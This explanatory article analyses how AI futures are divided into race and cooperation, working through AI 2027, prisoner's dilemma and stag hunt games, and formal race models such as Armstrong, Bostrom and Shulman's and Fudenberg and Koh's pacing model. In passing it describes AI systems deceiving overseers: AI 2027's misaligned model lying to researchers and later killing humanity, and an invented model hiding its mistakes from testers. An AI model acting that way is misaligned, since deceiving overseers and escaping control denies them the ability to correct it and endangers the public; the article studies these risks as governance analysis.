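# Race or Cooperation: How Scenarios of Advanced AI Are Divided, and Whether the Division Holds

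## What does it mean to sort AI futures into race and cooperation?

Many scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how rivals treat one another. In some, companies or governments race to build the most capable systems and neglect safety. In others, they cooperate and take the time needed for safety. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known presentation of this contrast, told as a single story with two endings. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting a later scenario by the same group, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*.

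In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds that its best AI has been lying to its researchers. The AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A Chinese rival is only a few months behind. If OpenBrain continues with this AI, it later kills humanity. If OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model, people survive, but a small committee holds great power over them. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, marks this decision as the branch point, the event or decision after which a scenario's versions of the future differ.

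*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead describes a choice between racing to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) and cooperating to reduce its risks, and calls this choice the central question of the technology's geopolitics. Slowdown and cooperation are different alternatives to racing, because developers can do either one without the other.

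### Why scenario writers build on one or two uncertainties

A scenario describes one way the future might go, without claiming that it will. A scenario set is a group of scenarios presented together for comparison. For example, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five futures without estimating how likely each is. It starts from what it calls critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose outcomes are not yet known.

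The simplest way to build scenarios uses two uncertainties. The British government's worksheet *Scenarios* (2024) describes a workshop of about three hours. Participants start with at least ten uncertainties and describe each as an axis between two opposite outcomes. They vote for the most important axis in each of two categories, such as technological and social. Then they cross the two chosen axes to make four quadrants and describe daily life in each. In the worksheet's example, which concerns a pandemic, one axis runs from cross-border collaboration to insularity and nationalism. Cooperation versus rivalry was a standard axis for scenario exercises on subjects far from AI.

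People stop at two uncertainties because each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of futures. FoAM notes in its guide to the method that one uncertainty yields two scenarios, two yield a matrix and three a volume, and that participants find anything larger hard to work with. GO-Science's earlier set of AI scenarios had five uncertainties and so 32 combinations, which the team cut to 13 by discarding incoherent ones and then to five by a vote of experts. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, reduced 25 parameters to nine, which still gives 512 combinations, and grouped the plausible ones into about ten types.

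A single axis is easier to grasp, but it combines several variables. GO-Science's axis of "global cooperation" runs from rivalry, conflict and broken supply chains at one end to shared standards and fairly stable supply chains at the other. Strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persist even at the cooperative end. CFG asks separately whether the American lead over China is under a year, whether both governments have launched large projects to outpace each other, and whether at least 20 countries have bound themselves to limit the most powerful models.

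Kokotajlo and colleagues arrived at a two-way split differently. Starting from the present, they repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

### Slowing down and cooperating are separate choices

In a race, each rival speeds up AI development, and may skip precautions, for fear that another will develop advanced AI first. In cooperation, rivals limit or coordinate their AI development by formal or tacit agreement. A slowdown is a lower pace of development that a developer chooses alone or with rivals.

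Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, both build frontier AI, the most capable models that exist at a given time. Alder has a six-month lead, but its newest model has begun to hide its mistakes from testers. Four things could happen next.

| | Both keep full speed | Someone slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | Alder releases the model anyway, and Birch hurries to match it. | Alder spends three months on tests. Birch carries on as before. |
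| **Agreement** | Each lets the other's engineers test its models before release. Neither trains more slowly. | Both cap the size of their training runs and admit inspectors. |

Alder slows down for its three months of tests without cooperating, while the exchange of testers is a form of cooperation that involves no slowdown. In a tacit agreement, Birch would see Alder ease off and do the same, and each would keep to the slower pace only as long as the other did. The inspectors in the last cell provide verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement.

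Published scenarios fill all these cells. In GO-Science's "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. In its "Augmented Growth", allied countries agree on safety standards while capabilities keep rising. OpenBrain's slowdown in *AI 2027* follows a 6 to 4 vote by its own oversight committee, with no treaty with China. *AI 2040*, the next scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, combines cooperation with a slowdown, as action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Even so, Rodriguez and Cox point out that the economy in that scenario still roughly doubles every year.

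Pacing, a narrower idea than slowing, means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work and institutions can keep up. Alder could halve its speed and still fail to pace itself if its testers needed four times as long. If safety research went quickly, Alder could pace itself while barely slowing.

### Two games with the same players

Arguments about whether rivals can hold back often rest on one of two small games. In each, Alder and Birch choose to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are rankings of the results from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), and Alder's comes first in each cell.

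**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch holds back, Alder gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Alder does better by racing in either case, and Birch faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, though each would get 2 if both held back. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

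**Stag hunt**

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Alder races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Its table differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that racing against a restrained rival is worth 2 and mutual restraint is worth 3, instead of the reverse. The swap makes mutual restraint an equilibrium alongside mutual racing, since in either case neither side gains by switching alone. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch holding back. Holding back then brings Alder 3*p* on average, and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back brings 2*p* and racing brings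 2*p* + 1, so racing is better however much Alder trusts Birch.

Players in a stag hunt therefore need confidence in one another, which verification can supply, while players in a prisoner's dilemma need a change in the payoffs. With the numbers above, any penalty of more than 1 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report the usual objection to a ban on superintelligence. States might all be better off with a ban, yet each has an incentive to defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reply that states face a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the stag hunt. They argue that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control.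 Racing alone would therefore risk the state's own survival, making it worth less than mutual restraint. The argument depends on leaders taking loss of control seriously, since those who think it unlikely will still value racing alone above mutual restraint.

In a third ordering, racing is not a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. In each round, an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe rival, who earns 0.6. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, and two safe players earn 1 each. Two unsafe players therefore do better in a round than two safe ones, an ordering that game theorists call deadlock. A risk of disaster that builds up with unsafe play can turn the game into a dilemma. Over the whole game, two consistently safe players expect 59 each,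 while two consistently unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Unsafe play is therefore worse for the pair once the risk passes about 13 percent. Below that figure, both players expect to earn more if both race than if both play safe, so they have no shared interest in stopping.

### Fear, lead and the price of safety

Even rivals who would prefer mutual restraint can end up racing. One common cause is what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures look like a threat to the other, which arms in turn and so confirms the first side's fears. Katzke and Futerman apply this logic to states that want only to survive. If the United States built superintelligence purely to protect itself, the same system might be able to disable China's nuclear forces and so prevent China from retaliating after an attack.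 China would have reason to treat the project as a threat to its existence, and perhaps to sabotage it or strike it before completion, whatever the United States said about its intentions. In stag hunt terms, each side's precautions lower the other's *p*.

The fear is strongest when the race is for a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of an American race for this advantage conflate: that AI could confer it, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that the attempt would still be its best option after rivals had responded. Advocates mostly argue for the last claim and assume the others. But a country can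 come out ahead of its rival and still be worse off than before the race began.

Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for an advantage of this kind in military affairs. The leap in capability must undermine nuclear deterrence, and it must be extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise keep rough parity through their own projects. If AI works more like electricity or the steam engine, a state may gain its advantage from diffusion, the spread of AI use across firms, public services and armed forces, and building the best model first would matter much less.

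Making an AI system safe also takes extra time or money, or reduces the system's performance. This burden is called the safety tax. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the dangerous model that OpenBrain shuts down could speed up AI research 70-fold, while its safer replacement manages only 20-fold.

A developer's lead determines how much of this tax it can absorb without falling behind. Alder, six months ahead of Birch, can spend three months on tests and still be three months ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same tests would put it a month behind, provided Birch skipped its own. If both spent three months on tests, Alder would keep its lead, whatever its size. This is the simplest reason to think that cooperation helps safety. It also shows that cooperation is unnecessary when one developer's lead is longer than the delay that safety requires.

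### Where the vocabulary came from

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a formal model of an AI race in 2013, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea of a decisive strategic advantage familiar. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda included racing among the subjects of the young field of AI governance. For years, as Mateusz observes, people who spoke of an "AI race" left it unclear whether they meant ordinary economic competition or a contest for control of the world. The second meaning became prominent in 2024, mainly through essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *AI 2027* turned it into a narrative in April 2025. *AI 2040*, from the same team, followed in July 2026 as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was presented as an attempt at prediction.

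### Two assumptions behind the contrast

Sorting futures into race and cooperation assumes that there is one race with one set of racers. Even *AI 2027* describes "twin arms races", one against China and one against other American companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that three kinds of race emerged in simulation games: between companies, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. If Alder and Birch are both American, a treaty between Washington and Beijing need not stop them from racing each other. If they merged, their race would end, but the race with China might intensify. Calling a whole future a "race" or "cooperative" hides such combinations, as well as whether everyone is pursuing the same goal.

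The contrast also assumes that AI can be made safe only if rivals cooperate, and that their cooperation is enough to make it safe. Either claim could be false while the other is true. The first would be false if Alder's lead were long enough for it to finish its tests and the tests worked. The second would be false if Alder and Birch kept every promise about the size of their training runs and still built, at the agreed pace, a system whose goals neither of them understood.

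## What do formal race models say about safety?

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, Alder and Birch can only race or hold back. A real developer decides how much testing to do and how much speed to give up for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents that choice in a small mathematical model, and several later models of AI races build on it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

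In the model, *n* teams, which may be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, representing its talent, money and other resources, and picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers never finish, so their precautions have no effect on the outcome.

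Complete safety lowers every team's score by one point. How much this matters depends on how far apart the teams' capabilities are. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is 5, two teams usually differ by more than a point, and the weaker one cannot catch up even by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.2, a weak team that takes no precautions beats a strong one that takes them all. So a high μ represents a technology for which skill and resources decide the race, while a low μ represents one for which recklessness does.

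Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The enmity number, *e*, depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as on how much the companies hate each other. If a company's leaders believe that a disaster would kill everyone, losing the market to a competitor is a small loss by comparison, and *e* is close to 0. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the model also fits lesser disasters, such as an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology. A company that expects this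 kind of disaster may see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as the accident, which makes *e* high even without hatred.

### How the gap sets the leader's safety

Suppose that Alder is more capable than Birch by a gap Δ, that both know it, and that Alder picks safety *s*. Birch can win only by going lower than *s* − Δ, which lifts its score just above Alder's. Its AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and since success is worth 1, that is also what Birch can expect to get. If Birch lets Alder win, Alder's AI works with probability *s* and Birch gets 1 − *e* when it does, or (1 − *e*) × *s* on average. Birch therefore leaves Alder in front as long as

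*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Alder's expected payoff from winning is *s*, so it chooses as much safety as it can without tempting Birch to overtake. The leader's safety is therefore Δ/*e*, the capability gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If Alder's capability is 0.8, Birch's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.6, the capability gap is 0.3, so Alder's safety is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If Alder chose a safety of 0.7 instead, its score would drop to 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and Birch could win with a safety just under 0.4. Winning would bring Birch almost 0.4, compared with the 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 it could expect if Alder won, so Birch would overtake. If Alder stays at 0.5, Birch would need a safety below 0.2 to win, which would bring it less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it can expect if Alder wins.

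In this equilibrium, Birch chooses a safety level of 0.2, which ties its score with Alder's, and the tie goes to the more capable team. Less safe equilibria also exist. A team that is going to lose anyway loses nothing by setting its own safety to zero, and Alder must then lower its safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues report only the safest equilibrium.

With the gap held at 0.3, enmity alone can move the race from no danger to a 70 percent chance of disaster.

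| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The race leaves both teams worse off. At enmity 0.6, Alder's expected utility is 0.5 and Birch's is 0.2. If both took every precaution, Alder would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.4. But if Alder takes every precaution, Birch can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7, which gets it almost 0.7 instead of 0.4. Alder would win without cutting corners if Birch took every precaution, so it cuts them only because Birch might. An agreement would therefore have to bind Birch, the team that is behind, and Birch would gain from it, getting 0.4 instead of 0.2.

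Lower enmity also raises safety, and it doesn't require an agreement about safety. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose Alder and Birch each pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they regard as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. In Bova and colleagues' formulas, the effective enmity then falls from 0.6 to 0.375. Alder's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and both developers' expected payoffs rise, to 0.64 for Alder and 0.4 for Birch. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the clause is hard to enforce, because a company that had just won such a prize might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

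A wider gap always makes the leader safer in this model, but not in all others. Emery-Xu and two co-authors, whose own model is described below, cite a dynamic race by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In that model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits to deploy until it has caught up with the leader, so the leader's safety depends on the laggard having something to lose.

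### More teams, and what they know

A third team far behind Alder and Birch would not change the example, because under public information only the gap between the top two teams matters. Extra teams do harm by narrowing that gap on average. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third of a point with two teams and a sixth with five.

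Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. Under public information, which is Alder and Birch's case, every team knows every team's capability. Under private information, each team knows only its own. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety of *x* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones.

In the last case, no information, teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, it raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. It also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*),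 again capped at 1.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.6 and μ is 1:

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 3 | 44% | 66% | 59% |
| 5 | 67% | 75% | 72% |

Under no information and under public information, adding teams increases the danger wherever there is any. Under private information, adding teams increases the danger when capability matters little (low μ) but reduces it when capability matters a great deal (high μ), because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At enmity 0.6 and μ = 5, for example, the risk is 3.4 percent with two teams and 2.4 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to influence the number of teams.

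*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports their concern about the number of competitors with a quite different model. Laboratories choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the prize for all. More laboratories make each one race harder, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on how many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory instead adds its own fixed danger, individual laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Those calculations use illustrative inputs, several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

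The model's oddest result, shown in the table, is that giving teams more information can raise the risk. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk is 17 percent. It rises to 58 percent when each team learns its own capability. Teams without this information are careful because they don't know whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory they already had. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which true knowledge does harm.

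Teams do not always run a greater risk when they know one another's capabilities as well as their own. In the table, public information is safer than private. With two teams and enmity still at 0.6, raising μ from 1 to 2 reverses the order, with a risk of 21 percent under private information and 27 percent under public. The two risks are equal at a μ of about 1.6. As μ grows, the risk falls faster under private information because a bad outcome then requires every team to be weak, which quickly becomes rare. Under public information it requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly.

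The abstract of the 2013 paper goes further than this, stating that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The body limits the claim about rivals' capabilities to high enmity or high μ. The version published in *AI and Society* as *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) kept the stronger claim in its abstract and added a caveat about whether the results would persist in "more realistic models and analysis".

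### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the 2013 model the highest score wins, by however little. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed that certainty. Their rivals are two states building a dangerous military technology, which could be a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. The trade-off between capability and safety is the same, but a higher score only improves the odds. If Alder's score is *a* and Birch's is *b*, Alder wins with probability

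exp(*ma*) / (exp(*ma*) + exp(*mb*)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 each team has an even chance of winning, whatever the scores. A lead of 0.1 gives Alder a 52 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 73 percent at *m* = 10 and 99 percent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described in 2013. Under public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues find a single equilibrium for every finite *m* above 0, and it approaches the gap divided by enmity as *m* grows. That limit is the safest of the 2013 equilibria, which is a good reason to choose it over the others.

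More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so both states keep their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk, unless it is zero, always rises with decisiveness under no information and private information. Under public information, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely noisy one. In their simulations, the risk climbs steeply and then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

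Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's strength. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Public information leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut corners if they find they are close. The danger from close rivals shrinks quickly as *m* falls, because cutting corners gains them little when the race is noisy. Under private information, a state that knows it is weak but not how far behind it is keeps taking risks for longer.

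In these models, then, openness about capabilities raises danger only when a small lead nearly decides the race, and even then only if enmity or μ is high enough. The threshold of 6 would move with a modest change in either of the values Emery-Xu and colleagues chose, because at those values the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk, about 49 percent, for private and public information.

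Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from this that states do better to know each other's capabilities early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, but that secrecy is safer near the finish. It is not obvious which stage frontier AI is in. A lead in computing power is close to decisive if larger training runs reliably produce better models, but not if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

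They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count, since a state that loses the race may still run dangerous tests along the way. The winner's safety makes up a fraction γ of overall safety, and the loser's makes up the rest. Under no information, with enmity at 0.9 and γ at one half, each state chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if the winner alone mattered (unless the maximum of 1 applies). Each chooses less because its precautions slow only itself, while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

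Formal models reach different results for laboratories that share their discoveries and for teams that only know each other's capabilities. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. Since none can get ahead, the laboratories slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. In the 2013 model, two teams with equal and known capabilities take no precautions, and disaster is certain. The results differ because a tied team in the 2013 model can still get ahead by dropping its precautions. Gan holds safety effort fixed, so research is the only way to pull ahead, and under full openness a laboratory's research also moves its rivals forward. Real releases are late and partial, as Gan notes, and companies that share their research can still skimp on testing.

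### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with past races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The American government believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its technology with the first Sputnik, and the United States, a close rival, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are openly far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up.

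The cases fit the model, though loosely in places, and Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it. They distinguish races for a new technology from races to stockpile existing weapons, and the American missile build-up is at least partly the second type. The Sputnik case is clearer evidence of haste than of danger.

Their example for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, physicists in several countries still published key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb could be built soon. The Manhattan Project later went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose in the same years as decisiveness, and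 the example cannot separate their effects.

### What the models leave out

In both models, each team chooses its level of safety once and keeps it until the race ends, so no team can start carefully and then respond to what its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium in small steps, each cutting its precautions in response to the others, but their mathematics covers only the equilibrium. Other models let teams adjust during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms can change speed or pause at any moment.

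In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play a repeated game. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, as Birch does in the 2013 model. Every calculation in the formal models depends on the size of the danger, but raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference in the experiment, though the researchers had predicted that it would. The findings about opponents and position come from exploratory analysis, and being ahead had a statistically significant effect in one version of it (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone.

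In both models, teams learn nothing during the race. Capabilities are fixed from the start, and every team knows exactly how much a given precaution improves safety. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a test may change their minds. Neither model allows for a team that wrongly believes itself safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave related gaps to future work, including decisiveness that changes as research advances, states that spy on each other, and states that choose to reveal their capabilities.

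In these models, governments appear only as contestants. No regulator sets a minimum level of safety or fines a team that falls short, and no court enforces a promise. In Alder and Birch's race, a rule that held Birch to full safety would eliminate the danger, so leaving regulators out raises the predicted risk considerably.

Every team also has the same stakes. Winning is worth 1 to each and disaster 0, and all share one level of enmity, although a start-up that would go bankrupt in second place has more to lose than a large company with other products. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. Risk then rises, partly because a democracy lowers its own safety when it faces an autocratic rival. They infer the difference between regimes from research on military casualties, not from technology races.

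The model assigns no payoff to people outside the race. Alder accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster because in a disaster it would lose only what it would have gained by winning. Bystanders would suffer the same disaster with no chance at the prize, and neither team takes their losses into account.

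## When do the models predict restraint?

In the race models so far, Alder and Birch each choose their precautions once and cannot change them. Real developers watch each other and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, so they could reach tacit agreements without a treaty. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released shortly after several heads of AI companies called for pacing in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would cooperate in this way.

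### A safety threshold that moves

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, either stays constant or grows as capability gets further above the threshold. If capability is already above the threshold, a pause doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

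A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). The number α measures how much a firm's own progress adds to its profit, and β how much its rival's progress takes away. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. Once capability reaches the threshold, pacing means advancing at exactly speed *g*.

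Suppose Alder and Birch start level on the threshold, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, and that the hazard λ is the same at every distance above it. If both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.1. With today's rate of profit set to 1, each firm's future is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 and the hazard acts like extra discounting, so each firm's future is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ). At a hazard of 0.05, about a 5 percent chance of disaster per unit of time, racing is worth 6.67. At a hazard of 0.2, about an 18 percent chance, it is worth 3.33.

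These figures compare both firms racing with both firms pacing. Neither firm can choose between these outcomes alone, because each controls only its own speed. Whether either outcome is an equilibrium also depends on what one firm would gain by changing its speed if the other did not.

The cost of slowing down alone is easy to work out in this example. Two units of time spent pacing instead of racing leave a firm one unit of capability lower, and they spare it 2λ of accumulated hazard. If Birch paces as well, the lost unit costs Alder α − β = 0.2 on the scale of the exponent, because Birch is a unit lower too. Pacing together is therefore worthwhile when 2λ is above 0.2. If Birch keeps racing, the lost unit costs Alder the full 0.5, and pacing is worthwhile only when 2λ is above 0.5. (Alder must be slightly ahead for this to apply, since a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce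 the danger by slowing down.)

| Hazard in the example | General condition | Equilibria from a level start on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing; lasting pacing is impossible |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | between the two values | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; permanent mutual racing is impossible |

At a hazard of 0.05, Alder can guarantee itself at least 6.67 by racing at full speed, because Birch can then never get ahead. No arrangement worth 5 could keep it from racing. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that both firms must then race at full speed forever also requires that the firms discount the future far more heavily than Alder and Birch do here.

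At a hazard of 0.2, the firms can settle into either pattern. If Alder speeds up and Birch sees this and follows at once, Alder gains no lead and its future is worth 3.33 instead of 5. One strategy that sustains pacing is the grim trigger, in which a firm paces until anyone races, then races forever. But if Alder expects Birch to race regardless, slowing down gives Alder a short safe interval and loses its lead. Fudenberg and Koh calculate a case of this kind, with a hazard that grows with distance. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing on and 0.3396 by letting its rival catch up first. The same firm facing the same danger would pace if it expected its rival to do so too. The middle range therefore works like the stag hunt, except that each player can watch the other throughout.

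Restraint also stops being the better choice when Alder and Birch are too far above the threshold. If they are level but already above it, they must wait for safety research to catch up while the danger continues and their profits don't grow. In the example, with a hazard of 0.2, racing on is better for them than waiting once they are more than 0.81 units above the threshold, a distance that safety research would need about 1.6 units of time to cover.

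Firms may also prefer a riskier arrangement to pacing. For part of the middle range (hazards from 0.1 to just under 0.2 in the example), Fudenberg and Koh prove that there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development above the threshold, and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. As in the 2013 model, the firms' payoffs leave out the public's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted those losses.

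### Faster safety research, patience and secrecy

If safety research speeds up from *g* = 0.5 to 0.8, pacing sacrifices less speed, and the boundaries in the example fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. A hazard of 0.05 used to rule out lasting pacing but now allows it, and a hazard of 0.2 now rules out permanent mutual racing. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because capability pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller loss of speed from pacing has the larger effect. Racing can still remain an equilibrium when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to distance, even if safety research moves almost as fast as a race.

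Patience has no effect on the boundaries when the hazard is constant. When the hazard grows with distance, the worst of the danger comes late in a race, and a patient firm gives it more weight. Suppose the hazard rises by 0.04 for every unit of distance. Fudenberg and Koh convert this into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. It is 0.083 at a discount rate of 0.3, which is too low for pacing, and 0.106 at a discount rate of 0.22, which is just high enough. A company that needs to impress investors this year is therefore harder to hold back than one that can wait, even if both agree about the danger.

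Pacing also requires firms to see each other's progress, but companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival cannot remove. In the example, with a hazard of 0.2, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than about 4.6 units of time. At that length, a firm that cheats is 2.3 units of capability ahead when its rival finds out, which doubles its profits compared with a level race. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is 0.25 or more, and fails however short the lag is if the hazard is below 0.1.

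Firms can therefore gain by committing to be open about unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, to track a company's internal progress, which would allow verification without a treaty. However, they assume that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until its release. This leaves out accidents like the one in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's misaligned AI is at work inside the company.

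### When stopping pays for a state

Governments care about more than profits. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing and pausing. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A pausing state takes full precautions and avoids that risk, but it is less likely to win if its rival races. One of the two states still wins in the end, so the pause is less final than the word "moratorium" suggests.

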